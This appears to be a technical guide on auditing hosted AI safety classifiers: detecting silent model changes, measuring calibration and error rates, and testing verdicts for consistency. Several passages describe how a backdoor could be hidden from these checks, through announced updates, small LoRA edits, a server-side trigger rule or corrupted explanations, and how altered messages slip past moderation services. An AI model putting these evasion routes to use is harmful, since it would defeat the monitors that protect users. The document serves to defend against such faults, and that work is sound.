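Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test for this situation. It needs a genuine copy of the model on the tester's own computer. The tester sends 100 ordinary-looking prompts to the provider, once each, and has the local copy answer each prompt 100 times. A program scores every reply by how unexpected its tokens are to the local copy. It then works out where the provider's reply falls among the 100 local ones, as a fraction r between 0 and 1. If both models are the same, the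 provider's reply is simply one more draw from the same source, and r is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far the n values of r, sorted from lowest to highest, depart from an even spread:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

The tester raises an alarm if an even spread would produce so large a value less than 5% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests sent to a substitute model from none to all, and averaged the test's chance of raising an alarm. The average was between 0.86 and 0.90 for hidden instructions that switch off a model's safety behaviour, and between 0.39 and 0.64 for copies compressed to 4 bits per weight. For two of the three models compressed to 8 bits, it was 0.05, which is what false alarms alone would produce. A change of hardware can also raise an alarm, as it did 9% of the time for a Llama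 model on a different graphics card. Zhu and colleagues did not try the test against a provider that knows how it works.

Customers of resellers can also use a test that needs no local copy. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask five simple multiple-choice questions 50 times each. They then use chi-squared tests to compare the counts of each answer with those from a trusted endpoint. They estimated the cost of an audit for four models, and it was less than five cents for each. They warn that a reseller may recognise the questions and that a change of settings alone can trigger an alarm.

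### A probe set for a classifier

None of these experiments used a safety classifier, but the methods carry over well. A hosted classifier that scores a message in a dozen categories returns a dozen numbers for each request, much like the log-probabilities of a single token. The scores can also have enough digits to show changes far too small to alter a label. One score in Mistral's documentation is 0.970687747001648.

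The main adaptation is to use different probes. A classifier will probably be almost certain that the letter "x" is safe, so the deployer should choose border inputs, which are messages with scores close to its threshold. Mid-range scores move the most when the model changes, since a shift that takes one score from 0.50 to 0.525 takes another only from 0.99 to 0.991. A small shift near the threshold also changes what the application blocks. Past user messages, with personal details removed, make good probes because they look like ordinary traffic.

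A deployer that rents an open-weight classifier such as Llama Guard 4 can apply the idea behind the rank-based test using a local copy. It can run a sample of live messages through the copy and compare the results with the provider's, which leaves the provider no separate probes to recognise.

The following example uses invented numbers. A deployer blocks content above 0.5. It selects 200 past messages that score between 0.35 and 0.65, ten on each of 20 subjects, and proceeds as follows:

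1. Over three weeks, it sends every probe 199 times and records the lowest and highest score that each one gets. This range is the probe's normal noise.
2. From then on, it sends every probe once a day and counts how many score outside their range.
3. It raises an alarm if the count is eight or more.

If nothing has changed, each new score is just one more reading like the 199 before it. The chance that it is the lowest or the highest of the 200 is 2/200, or 1%, so on a normal day about two probes will be outside their range. If the probes vary independently, the chance of eight or more is

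1 − Σ C(200, k) · 0.01ᵏ · 0.99²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.1%, summing over k from 0 to 7.

That is about one false alarm every 2.7 years. An alarm at seven would give one or two a year.

The test is sensitive. If each probe's score normally varies with a standard deviation of 0.01 and an update lowers all the scores by 0.02, roughly a quarter of the probes would fall outside their range, and the deployer would know on the first day. A deployer that gets only labels could still notice the change, but it would be less obvious. On a normal day, about five probes would get a label other than their usual one because their scores are so close to the threshold, and after the update about 13 would.

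The 0.1% depends on the probes varying independently, and they may not. Probes sent in the same minute may go to the same machine and all shift together. The deployer should spread them over the day and check after a month or two that the count averages about two. If the count is often higher, the limit needs to be higher too, which is partly why the log-probability researchers used such a strict rule.

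The deployer should also compare new scores with the range it recorded when it set its threshold, not with the previous day's scores. A classifier whose scores fall by 0.001 a day looks steady from one day to the next, but after 20 days its scores are 0.02 lower. When the deployer sets a new threshold for a new version, it has to record new ranges. Deployers that run a downloaded classifier can use the same probes to check whether new hardware or serving software has shifted the scores.

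The probes cover 20 subjects to catch a classifier that starts to flag everything on one harmless subject, such as a prescription drug. If the subject makes up 0.1% of traffic, 200 messages chosen at random have only an 18% chance of including even one about it. With ten probes on the drug, all ten scores would jump and set off the alarm, but the deployer must have thought to include that subject beforehand.

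### Harmless alarms and silent faults

An alarm shows that the classifier's answers have changed, but not whether they have become worse. One of the 37 changes that Chauvin and colleagues found was probably superficial, since only the text of the tokens changed, not the probabilities. An update may also make a classifier more accurate. The deployer needs labelled examples from its own traffic to find out what happened to the classifier's error rates. But it shouldn't dismiss an alarm just because the provider changed only its infrastructure. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded the replies of its Claude models and went undetected for weeks. At the peak they affected 16% of requests to one model, according to Chauvin and colleagues in the B3IT paper.

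If someone poisoned the classifier before the deployer first used it, the poisoned scores are the baseline. The probes will give the same results every day, and pinning will keep the poisoned version in place. The deployer will need another way to find the fault.

Probes can catch a backdoor added later even if none of them contains the trigger, because planting one usually takes further training, which tends to shift ordinary scores a little. Zhu and colleagues detected fine-tuning on harmful material within the first pass through 500 examples. Very small updates are harder to detect, especially with LoRA, a technique that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Chauvin and colleagues found that one step of LoRA changed a model about 3,000 times less than one step of full fine-tuning, and all the methods they compared struggled to detect it. An attacker could also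 train the classifier to keep its other scores steady. Someone with access to the provider's servers could leave the model unchanged and add a line of ordinary software that returns "safe" whenever a certain phrase appears, which wouldn't affect the score of any probe without that phrase.

A backdoor is easiest to hide in an announced update. Most of the scores change for legitimate reasons, so the deployer expects the alarm, then sets a new threshold and records new ranges using a model that already contains the backdoor. Huang and colleagues' attack on guard models also used an update. A deployer can limit the risk by testing the new version before switching to it, for as long as the provider keeps the old one available.

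Fixed probes also cannot detect changes in the traffic. If attackers adopt new wording that the classifier has never handled well, its scores on 200 old messages will stay the same while it misses more and more of the new ones.

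## The case for measuring errors on one's own traffic

To find out whether a classifier's verdicts are right, not just whether they have changed, a deployer must have people label a sample of its own messages as harmful or harmless and compare the labels with the verdicts. Unlike a probe set, these labels can reveal a fault that was there from the start, because a reviewer can recognise a harmful message without knowing how the classifier used to score it.

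Pinterest draws and labels a new random sample from its platform every day to estimate what share of views went to content that breaks a given policy (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). User reports can't replace the sample, partly because some people who look for harmful content don't report it. Pinterest uses the labels to measure its platform rather than a classifier, but a deployer can compare such labels with its classifier's verdicts to estimate the classifier's false-positive and false-negative rates.

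### Measuring calibration

The deployer can also use labels to check whether scores can be read as probabilities. To draw a *reliability diagram*, the deployer sorts labelled messages into bins by score and plots the fraction of harmful messages in each bin against the bin's average score. If the classifier is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean that the scores are too high.

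The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of messages in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |h_b − s_b|

Here n_b is the number of messages in bin b, N is the total, h_b is the share that is harmful and s_b is the average score. The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each score pᵢ and its label yᵢ, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless:

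Brier = (1/N) · Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better for both. In this invented example, a classifier gives 1,000 labelled messages only four different scores.

| Score | Messages | Harmful | Share harmful | Gap | Added to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 600 | 60 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 30 | 30% | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 50 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| 0.9 | 200 | 130 | 65% | 0.25 | 0.050 |

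The ECE is 0.08 and the Brier score is 0.163. Most of the calibration error comes from the bottom row, where only 65% of messages scored 0.9 are harmful. A useless classifier can also have a low ECE. One that gave every message a score of 0.27, the overall share of harmful messages, would have an ECE of zero but could not distinguish harmful messages from harmless ones. Its Brier score would be 0.197, worse than 0.163, so a deployer should compute both measures.

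Studies of guard models often compute ECE from the model's confidence in its own verdict. A message with a harm score of 0.1 then counts as "safe" with 90% confidence.

### How well calibrated guard models are

In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2025), Liu, Huang and colleagues tested nine open guard models on 12 benchmarks. Average ECE on user prompts ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the first Llama Guard. On model responses, it ranged from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0% for a classifier from the HarmBench project. An ECE above 10% is usually considered poor. Most of the models were overconfident, and on one test set Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with over 90% confidence.

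The variation between test sets matters more to a deployer than the averages. WildGuard's ECE on prompts was 4.4% on one benchmark and 33.8% on another. When it judged responses to jailbreaks, its ECE ranged from 9.2% to 37.3% depending on which language model wrote the responses. Each model's subset had only 33 to 69 responses, so some of the spread is noise. Still, a deployer that switches its chatbot to a new language model should recheck its classifier's calibration, even if the classifier is unchanged.

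Some of the worst figures reflect the choice of test set. Two of the prompt benchmarks contain only harmful messages, so Llama Guard's 68.1% on one of them mostly means that it confidently passed harmful prompts. Liu and colleagues give no calibration figures for hosted services, including OpenAI's and Microsoft's, because those services' scores are not simple probabilities.

The preprint dates from October 2024, before the release of Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard and Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) tested Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard against their own model, LLaDA-Guard, which compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain the words of a message. LLaDA-Guard had an average ECE of 8.75%, against 13.84% for Qwen3Guard, so a strong recent guard can still be above 10%. The figures don't show whether guard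 models have improved, because LLaDA-Guard's developers ran the comparison themselves and their benchmarks differ from the earlier ones.

Poor calibration can make a default threshold nearly useless. Lek and colleagues found that the smallest ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, ranked harmful content well on one set of responses, with an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.91. But at a threshold of 0.5, its F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall, was only 0.26 because too few of the harmful responses scored above the threshold. A deployer with labeled responses could have found a better threshold.

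### Two ways to repair scores

*Temperature scaling* pulls overconfident scores towards 0.5 by an amount that the deployer works out from labels:

1. The deployer converts each labelled message's score p to log-odds, z = ln(p / (1 − p)).
2. It divides z by a number T, the temperature, and converts the result back to a score, q = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)).
3. It tries different values of T and keeps the one that minimises −(1/N) · Σ [yᵢ ln qᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − qᵢ)], a measure that penalises confident errors heavily.
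4. It checks the ECE on other labelled messages, then applies the same T to all new scores.

With T = 3, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.82, 0.9 becomes 0.68, and 0.5 stays the same. The messages' ranking by score doesn't change. A deployer that blocks above 0.9 needs to lower its threshold to 0.68, or its filter will become much laxer.

*Contextual calibration* needs no labels. The deployer sends the classifier an input with no content, such as a single space, and treats any preference in the answer as bias. It divides the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" for each real message by those for the space, then rescales them to add up to 1. Llama Guard 3 gave the space a 90.5% probability of being safe. If it gives a message 80% for "safe" and 20% for "unsafe", the corrected probability of "unsafe" is

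(0.20 / 0.095) / (0.20 / 0.095 + 0.80 / 0.905) = 70%.

The method has flipped the verdict, which temperature scaling never does at a threshold of 0.5. The reasoning behind it is also doubtful for a safety classifier, because a blank message is harmless and "safe" is the right label for it.

The results were mixed. On prompts, contextual calibration lowered the average ECE of five models by 0.2 to 2.9 percentage points but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. On responses, temperature scaling lowered the average ECE of eight of the nine models by 0.5 to 3.3 points. Liu and colleagues had few labels, so they fitted each temperature on one benchmark of 450 prompts and used it on all the others. On that benchmark, Llama Guard's ECE fell from 20.5% to 9.4%. Part of that gain comes from testing on the same data used for fitting, but the gain also suggests that a temperature should be fitted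 on the traffic it will be used on.

In *Safety-Flag* (2026), Hu got much larger gains by fitting and testing on separate halves of the same pool of messages. Fitting one temperature per model cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 for six general-purpose language models acting as moderators. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, so all six models had been badly overconfident. Hu did not rescale the dedicated guards in the study. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that a single temperature reduced ECE from 4.3% to 1.5% for another guard, which outputs only a label.

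The same paper describes a guard that reasons in text before it gives a verdict. Temperature scaling would not help this guard, because 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one, and rescaling cannot separate messages that have the same score. When the threshold had to keep false positives to 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall. Other guards that reason first, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, may have this problem, so a deployer should check the spread of scores before relying on a threshold. Deployers who have the weights can also retrain the guard. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reduced the ECE of Llama Guard models by 35% to 40% by training them for robustness, but the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 still had an ECE of about 23% on one benchmark.

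### Calibrated scores and wrong verdicts

Hu's study also shows that a model's calibration reveals little about its errors. The study ran the six general models and four dedicated guards on the same items, about 200 from each of seven benchmarks. Half of the items were harmful. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items. OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful ones, although it had the lowest ECE of the five models Hu ranked. Temperature scaling changed neither error rate.

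The guards raised fewer false alarms than the general models, with false positive rates from 4% to 19%. Their miss rates varied much more. WildGuard missed 11% of harmful items, Llama Guard 3 missed 35% and ShieldGemma missed 50%, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm. WildGuard's training data overlaps one of the benchmarks, which may make its result look better than it is.

Which errors matter depends on how much of the traffic is harmful. Hu compares models by their expected cost per message,

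R = (1 − π) · F + π · λ · M,

where π is the base rate, F the false positive rate, M the miss rate, and λ the cost of a miss relative to a false positive. At a base rate of 0.5%, OLMo-2-7B is cheaper than the far more accurate Qwen2.5-32B unless a miss costs about 39 times as much as a false positive. This seems absurd for a model that misses more than half of all harmful content, but there are 199 harmless messages for every harmful one, and OLMo-2-7B wrongly flags fewer of them. A deployer has to decide what a miss is worth before it can say which classifier is better.

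### Predicting when a verdict is wrong

Human review is expensive, so several groups have tried to send people only the verdicts that are likely to be wrong. The simplest way is to review the verdicts with the lowest confidence. When Hu simulated a review of the least confident half, the error rate on the rest fell from 26% to 15% on average, but for OLMo-2-7B it fell only from 32% to 25%.

In *LLM Performance Predictors* (AAMAS 2026), Bachar, Levi and colleagues train a second, much smaller model to predict whether a language model's verdict is correct. The smaller model's inputs are the probabilities of the possible answers, the confidence that the language model states in words, and whether the language model first answered that the evidence or the policy was inconclusive. People review any verdict whose predicted chance of being correct is below a threshold, which the researchers set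 to minimise the combined cost of reviews and errors.

On a public set of moderation texts, this method cut the estimated cost for GPT-4o-mini to $38, from $127 if every verdict were trusted. Choosing cases for review by the best single confidence measure would have cost $132, because it sent 331 cases to reviewers, compared with 148 under this method. On a set of videos, the method reduced costs for most of the commercial models but not for three open-weight ones.

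These savings may not carry over to a safety filter. Bachar and colleagues fixed the number of errors at 135 in a test set of roughly 900 cases, a much higher error rate than the roughly 1% in the running example. They also assumed that a review costs 64% as much as an error, whereas a missed threat may cost thousands of times as much as a review. They tested no dedicated guard models. The second model also needs labelled cases, from which it learns the signs of ordinary mistakes. A backdoored classifier can be confidently wrong without showing any of those signs.

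### Correcting for the base rate

Most test sets contain far more harmful content than live traffic does, and a score that is calibrated on one will be too high on the other. The correction follows from Bayes' rule, which is easiest to write in odds (the chance that a message is harmful divided by the chance that it is not):

odds given the score = odds before the score × L

L is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more often harmful messages get that score than harmless ones do. Suppose a classifier is calibrated on a test set that is half harmful. The odds before the score are 1, and a score of 0.9 means odds of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, so L is 9. In live traffic with a base rate of 0.5%, the odds before the score are 0.005 / 0.995, or 1 to 199. The odds given a score of 0.9 are then 9 / 199, and the probability of harm is

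9 / (9 + 199) = 4.3%.

A message would need a score of 0.995 to be as likely harmful as not. Blocking at 0.9 may still be sensible if the harm is severe enough, but a score of 0.9 does not mean that a message is 90% likely to be harmful.

The correction assumes that L is the same on the benchmark and in live traffic, which may not be true. Some benchmarks include harmless questions written to look dangerous, which get high scores more often than ordinary chat does. With such a benchmark, L would be higher in live traffic, and the true figure would be higher than the corrected one. The deployer can check by labelling 200 live messages that score about 0.9. If the correction is right, about nine of them will be harmful.

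The deployer also needs to know its base rate. If it knows its recall r and false positive rate f, it can calculate the base rate from the share of messages flagged, using the Rogan–Gladen correction:

π = (share flagged − f) / (r − f)

In the running example this gives (1.445% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.5%. But if the true false positive rate were 1.2%, the answer would be 0.28%. When harm is rare, a small error in the false positive rate changes the estimate far more than a similar error in recall. A large enough labelled sample avoids this problem, and *Uncertainty Estimation For Community Standards Violation In Online Social Networks* (2020) combines a small sample with the classifier's scores on all the traffic.

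### What labels cost

Reviewing flagged messages takes the least effort of any labelling, and many deployers already do it to handle complaints. In the running example, a deployer who reviewed 200 flags would find about 31% of them correct, give or take six or seven percentage points. That is a good estimate of precision, but it gives no information about misses, since missed messages are never flagged.

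Misses take many more labels to find, because only 0.05% of the messages that the classifier passes are harmful (500 of 985,550 a day). A random sample of 1,000 passed messages contains half a harmful message on average, and 60% of such samples contain none. The deployer would need about 49,000 labels to find 25 misses, which is enough to estimate the total number of misses to within about 40%. A small deployer can't afford that many labels alone, which is one reason to pool labels with others.

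Finding no misses is weak evidence that there are none. If a share p of the passed messages is harmful, the chance of finding none in n labels is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, since −ln 0.05 is about 3. By this *rule of three*, a deployer who finds no misses in n labels can be 95% confident that the true share is below 3/n. With no misses in 1,000 labels, the limit is 0.3%, or 2,957 missed messages a day, so recall could be as low as 4,500 / (4,500 + 2,957) = 60%.

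Language models can do much of the reading. Pinterest uses one to label its samples, at less than a tenth of the cost of human review alone. But Dobi and colleagues warn that the labelling model's false positives dominate when harm is rare. If the model wrongly labels just 0.1% of harmless messages as harmful, it will add about 985 false alarms to a day's count of missed harmful messages, against at most 500 real misses. People should therefore check every message that the model labels harmful. That is only one or two in each thousand, though the check won't recover harmful messages that the model overlooks.

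### Sampling by score

A deployer can find more misses per label by choosing messages whose scores are just below the threshold. To keep the estimate fair, it has to count each message according to how likely the sample was to include it:

estimated misses = Σ yᵢ / cᵢ

Here cᵢ is the chance that the sample included message i. A harmful message that had a 1 in 100 chance of being included counts as 100 harmful messages.

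Suppose 50,000 of the passed messages score above 0.1 and contain 400 of the 500 misses. Each day, the deployer labels 500 of those messages and 500 of the remaining 935,550. It finds four misses a day on average, eight times as many as with random sampling. But the standard deviation of the daily estimate falls only from about 700 to 480, because each of the rare misses found in the low-scoring group counts as 1,871 misses. The deployer still has to average over several weeks.

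Pinterest's results were similar. It found 6 to 11 times as many violations per label in three policy areas when it weighted its sample by score. In a simulation with a 0.5% base rate, weighting narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, but very strong weighting widened it again. When Dobi and colleagues simulated a decline in the scores' accuracy, the interval widened by up to 63%, while the bias stayed below 0.3%. A deployer that doubts its classifier can therefore still use the scores to choose a sample, because bad scores make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, provided that every message has some chance of selection.

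Over a month, even random sampling can detect drift that fixed probes don't catch. If attackers adopt new wording and recall falls from 90% to 80%, labeling 1,000 random items a day would reveal about 30 misses in a month instead of 15. If recall were still 90%, 30 or more misses would occur in fewer than one month in a thousand.

### An alarm on reversed decisions

Daily reviews of flagged messages also produce *reversed decisions*, where a reviewer overturns a flag because the message was harmless. With 200 reviews a day, the running example would have about 138 reversals, normally varying by six or seven either way. The fault that flags everything on one harmless subject would raise the average to about 142. That is too small a rise to notice on any one day, but a *cumulative sum* can detect it by adding up the excess:

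Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

xₜ is the day's number of reversals, and k is a reference value halfway between the normal level and the level worth detecting, here 140. Starting from zero, counts of 144, 138 and 146 give sums of 4, 2 and 8. The sum keeps falling back towards zero on normal days, because the average count is below k, and tends to climb after the fault. If the deployer raises an alarm when the sum passes 35, a standard approximation gives about one false alarm a year and an average delay of 18 days for this fault.

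The table compares this alarm with daily labels of passed messages for each of the four faults in the running example.

| Fault | 200 flags reviewed a day | 1,000 random passed messages a day | 1,000 passed messages a day, chosen by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) False positives triple | Alarm on day 1 or 2 | Not caught | Not caught |
| (b) One harmless subject always flagged | Alarm after about 18 days; subject visible on day 1 | Not caught | Not caught |
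| (c) A trigger hides 20 harmful messages | Not caught | One such message every 7 weeks | One such message every 3 months |
| (d) "Safe" to everything | No flags to review | Usually caught on day 1 | Usually caught on day 1 |

Reviewers could spot fault (b) well before the alarm, because about 13 of the first day's 200 flags would concern the same drug, compared with about one a week before. Unlike a probe set, this method works even if the deployer hadn't thought of the subject beforehand, but someone has to read the reversed messages, not just count them.

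Fault (d) leaves no flagged messages to review, so the cumulative sum stays at zero and looks healthy. Labeling 1,000 passed messages a day would reveal the fault, because they would contain five harmful messages on average instead of 0.5. An alarm set at four or more harmful messages would detect the fault on the first day about three times in four and give a false alarm about every 18 months. An alert for any day without flags is simpler and requires no labeling.

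Labels do little to reveal fault (c). When a reviewer finds a message with the trigger, it looks like any other miss, and there are about 25 ordinary misses for each one. Choosing messages by the poisoned classifier's scores slows the search, because the backdoor gives messages with the trigger low scores and the sample mostly leaves them out. The deployer could instead use another classifier's scores, which would favour messages that the second classifier rates as harmful but the poisoned one passed. This works only if the second classifier does not respond to the same trigger.

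## The case for testing decisions for consistency

A deployer can find some errors without paying for labels by checking whether a classifier's verdicts are consistent. If the classifier flags a threat but passes the same threat in different words, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. A program can find thousands of these contradictions in unlabelled messages, but it can't determine which verdict is wrong, and it finds nothing if the classifier makes the same mistake every time.

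### Changes that should not alter the verdict

Software engineers use *metamorphic testing* on programs whose correct output they don't know. They change the input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, then check whether it does. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) applied this in *MTTM* to text moderation services from Google, Baidu and Huawei. They took messages that a service had flagged, altered them in ways that people use to get past filters, and counted how many then passed. The alterations got up to 83.9% of messages past Google's service, 51% past Baidu's and 82.5% past Huawei's, though some had no effect on Baidu's or Huawei's. Two annotators rated the toxicity of 1,100 altered messages at an average of 4.51 out of 5, so most had kept their meaning.

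Two years later, *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software* (2025) did the same for five commercial services that moderate sound recordings. The average share of altered recordings that passed ranged from 16.7% for Nextdata to 51.1% for Tencent.

Those alterations imitate deliberate evasion. Ordinary rewording is a milder test, and *Guarding the Meaning* applied it to chatbot responses rated by six open guard models. At least one rewording changed the label for at most 0.8% of the responses that a guard had confidently rated safe, but for between 36% and 75% of those confidently rated unsafe. One guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a 98% chance of being safe, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 41%.

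Some of the changed labels may have been correct, because some rewordings may have changed the meaning. A small language model checked each rewording for this, but on a standard test, only 64% of the sentence pairs it accepted were close in meaning. A deployer that runs this kind of test should have a person read some of the rewordings.

A consistent classifier may still be inaccurate. For example, one that answers "safe" to everything would pass every rewording test. When *Guarding the Meaning* trained guards to give each rewording its group's average score, labels rarely changed between rewordings, but accuracy fell by about one percentage point because scores drifted towards "safe".

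Translation is a harder test for many classifiers. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) notes that safety classifiers perform worse in languages with little training text. A deployer can take messages that the classifier flagged in English, translate them into the other languages its users speak, and count how many pass. If many pass in only one language, the classifier is probably weak in that language, although the translation may have softened the messages.

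A deployer can also divide a long text and check each part. *LongGuard* (2026) placed harmful passages in texts of different lengths, the longest 128 times as long as the shortest, and found that checking in chunks restored detection that guards lost in long texts. But a classifier that passes a text and flags one of its parts is not always contradicting itself. For example, a court report may quote a threat that would be harmful on its own. Flagging a text but none of its parts is not a contradiction either, because harmless parts can add up to something harmful.

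When a verdict changes, the change alone doesn't show a deployer whether a correct verdict became wrong or a wrong one became correct. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) counts the two cases separately. It adds retrieved documents that don't affect safety to a guard's input, as many chatbots do when they look up information, and compares each changed verdict with the true label. A deployer can do the same by labelling only the messages whose verdicts changed.

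In principle, rewording can also expose a backdoor. If the trigger is a fixed phrase, rewording the message will usually remove it, and the classifier will then flag the message. In the running example, this would catch about 18 of the 20 messages hidden each day, but the deployer would have to reword nearly a million messages a day. If up to 0.8% of the other passed messages also changed label, as in the guard tests, reviewers would have to find the 18 among as many as 7,900 others.

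### When a changed verdict is legitimate

If a classifier reads a written policy, as gpt-oss-safeguard does, its verdicts should change when the policy's meaning changes, but not when only the wording does. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested both properties in five general-purpose language models acting as safety judges. Each judge read records of what AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had done and decided whether the behaviour was safe.

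The researchers kept the records fixed and varied the policy. Some rewrites were meant to preserve the policy's meaning, and three annotators had to agree that six features had stayed the same, including its scope, its exceptions and how much risk it tolerates. Another test replaced a strict policy with a lenient one. The researchers also repeated identical requests to measure how often the verdict changed anyway.

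| Judge | Verdicts that changed on repetition | Extra changes after an equivalent rewrite | Verdicts that changed under a lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

To interpret any consistency test, a deployer needs to know how often the model changes its verdict when the same input is repeated. GPT-5.4-mini changed about 8% of its verdicts after an equivalent rewrite, but it also changed nearly 7% when the input was repeated unchanged. Claude Haiku changed fewer verdicts overall, and the rewrite caused most of those changes.

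The direction of a change also helps to show whether it is legitimate. Of the 516 verdicts that changed under the lenient policy, 515 went from unsafe to safe, as they should have, so the judges were clearly applying the policy. Yet moving the policy's exceptions to the front changed 9.1% of DeepSeek's verdicts, beyond the changes that occur on repetition. Adding irrelevant details such as version numbers changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, depending on the judge. A deployer that puts a revision date in its policy text may therefore be altering its filter slightly with every revision.

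Changed verdicts matter less on borderline cases, where people disagree too, so a deployer can avoid much of that disagreement by testing on clear cases. Weng and colleagues found that 18% to 43% of all the verdict changes they saw were on clear cases after an equivalent rewrite. They call this an upper bound, since moving an exception may draw attention to a different rule. These results come from general models judging agents, and a dedicated guard that reads single messages may be more or less consistent.

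### Checking the stated reason against the message

If a classifier gives a reason with its verdict, the deployer can compare the reason with the message. An attacker who plants a backdoor usually trains the model to give a chosen label, but not to justify it. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, found that the stated reason then often has little to do with the message. Their method, Groundedness Drift, measures the mismatch from the words that the two share:

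D = 1 − max(W, C)

W is the share of meaningful words in the reason that also appear in the message, leaving out stock words common in most explanations. C is the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the reason and the clause of the message it most resembles, with more weight on rare words. If four of five meaningful words appear in the message and C is 0.6, D is 0.2. If the reason and message share no words, D is 1.

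The deployer sets its limits using 256 clean messages, meaning ordinary ones without a trigger:

1. It asks the classifier for a label and a one-sentence summary for each message.
2. It computes D for each and groups the messages by the label that the classifier gave.
3. For each label, it chooses a limit that 5% of the messages exceed.
4. It sends a new message to a reviewer if D is above the limit for that message's label.

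The deployer doesn't need to know the correct labels or the trigger. It can't be certain that the 256 messages are clean, but in the running example a random sample of that size would have only about a 1 in 200 chance of including any of the 20 triggered messages. The sample would include only about four flagged messages, too few to set a limit for the label "unsafe", so the deployer should add more flagged messages.

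Liu and Zou tested the method on two models with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. They used two datasets of film reviews and one each of questions, toxic comments and news articles. They tested four families of attack, with triggers ranging from rare words to whole sentences. They trained each combination of model, dataset and attack three times, which produced 120 backdoored classifiers. Without any check, the triggers worked at least 98.7% of the time.

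Groundedness Drift let through 1.3% to 1.9% of triggered comments in the toxicity data and sent 2.5% to 3.7% of clean ones to review. It let through less than 1% of triggered film reviews and questions. For this comparison, Liu and Zou set the limits afterwards on clean test messages instead of the 256, so a deployer's results may differ somewhat.

News topics were harder. With Qwen, one attack family got 50.3% of triggered articles through, and the other three got between 1.2% and 9.8% through. With Mistral, all four got about 1% through. The weakness seems to depend on the explanations a particular model generates. Liu and Zou reran the worst case once, sampling five explanations for each article and using the highest D. This reduced the share to 5.3% but took five times as much computation.

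Other detectors did far worse on the same models. Like a rewording test, BBCaL edits a message and checks whether the label stays the same. On the toxicity data, it missed about 99% of triggered comments with Qwen, partly because many of its scores were tied and it flagged almost nothing. That result is discouraging for finding triggers by rewording. A method that checks whether the model's reasoning supports its answer missed 89% to 99%. Comparing words worked better than judging the argument, perhaps because a model can produce a fluent argument for a label without mentioning much of the message.

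In the toxicity experiment, the planted label was "toxic", so the backdoor made the classifier flag harmless comments. Liu and Zou did not test a trigger that makes a safety classifier pass harmful messages, which is the more dangerous fault. Their method may work less well there, because explanations of why a message is safe often describe what it does not contain. Even an accurate explanation may therefore share few words with the message.

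The method also creates a lot of work for reviewers. At a million messages a day, sending 2.5% to 3.7% of them to review would add 25,000 to 37,000 to a queue that already has 14,450 flags. A deployer would probably have to limit the check to the traffic where a miss would do the most harm.

An attacker who knows about the method can corrupt the explanation as well as the label. Liu and Zou tested this attack on news articles with Qwen. A stronger check still missed 46% to 63% of triggered articles when reviewers read 10% of clean traffic. The check needs up to 12 calls per message and relies on the compromised classifier's own answers. Liu and Zou consider it useful for choosing what people should review, but too weak to block content automatically.

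Both checks work only with classifiers that give reasons, such as gpt-oss-safeguard.

### Comparing two classifiers

A deployer that gets only labels can run a second classifier on the same messages and see where the verdicts differ. Let x₁ be the share of messages that only the first classifier gets wrong, x₂ the share that only the second gets wrong, and b the share that both get wrong. Their error rates are then

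e₁ = x₁ + b and e₂ = x₂ + b.

With yes-or-no verdicts, two wrong answers to the same message are always the same answer. The classifiers therefore disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong, and the disagreement rate is d = x₁ + x₂. Adding the error rates gives

e₁ + e₂ = d + 2b.

Since b cannot be negative, the error rates add up to at least d. If two classifiers disagree on 6% of messages, at least one of them is wrong on 3% or more. If they never disagree, both error rates equal b, which could be anything from 0 to 100%, so agreement doesn't show that either classifier is accurate. The same equation holds for one classifier's verdicts on two wordings of each message.

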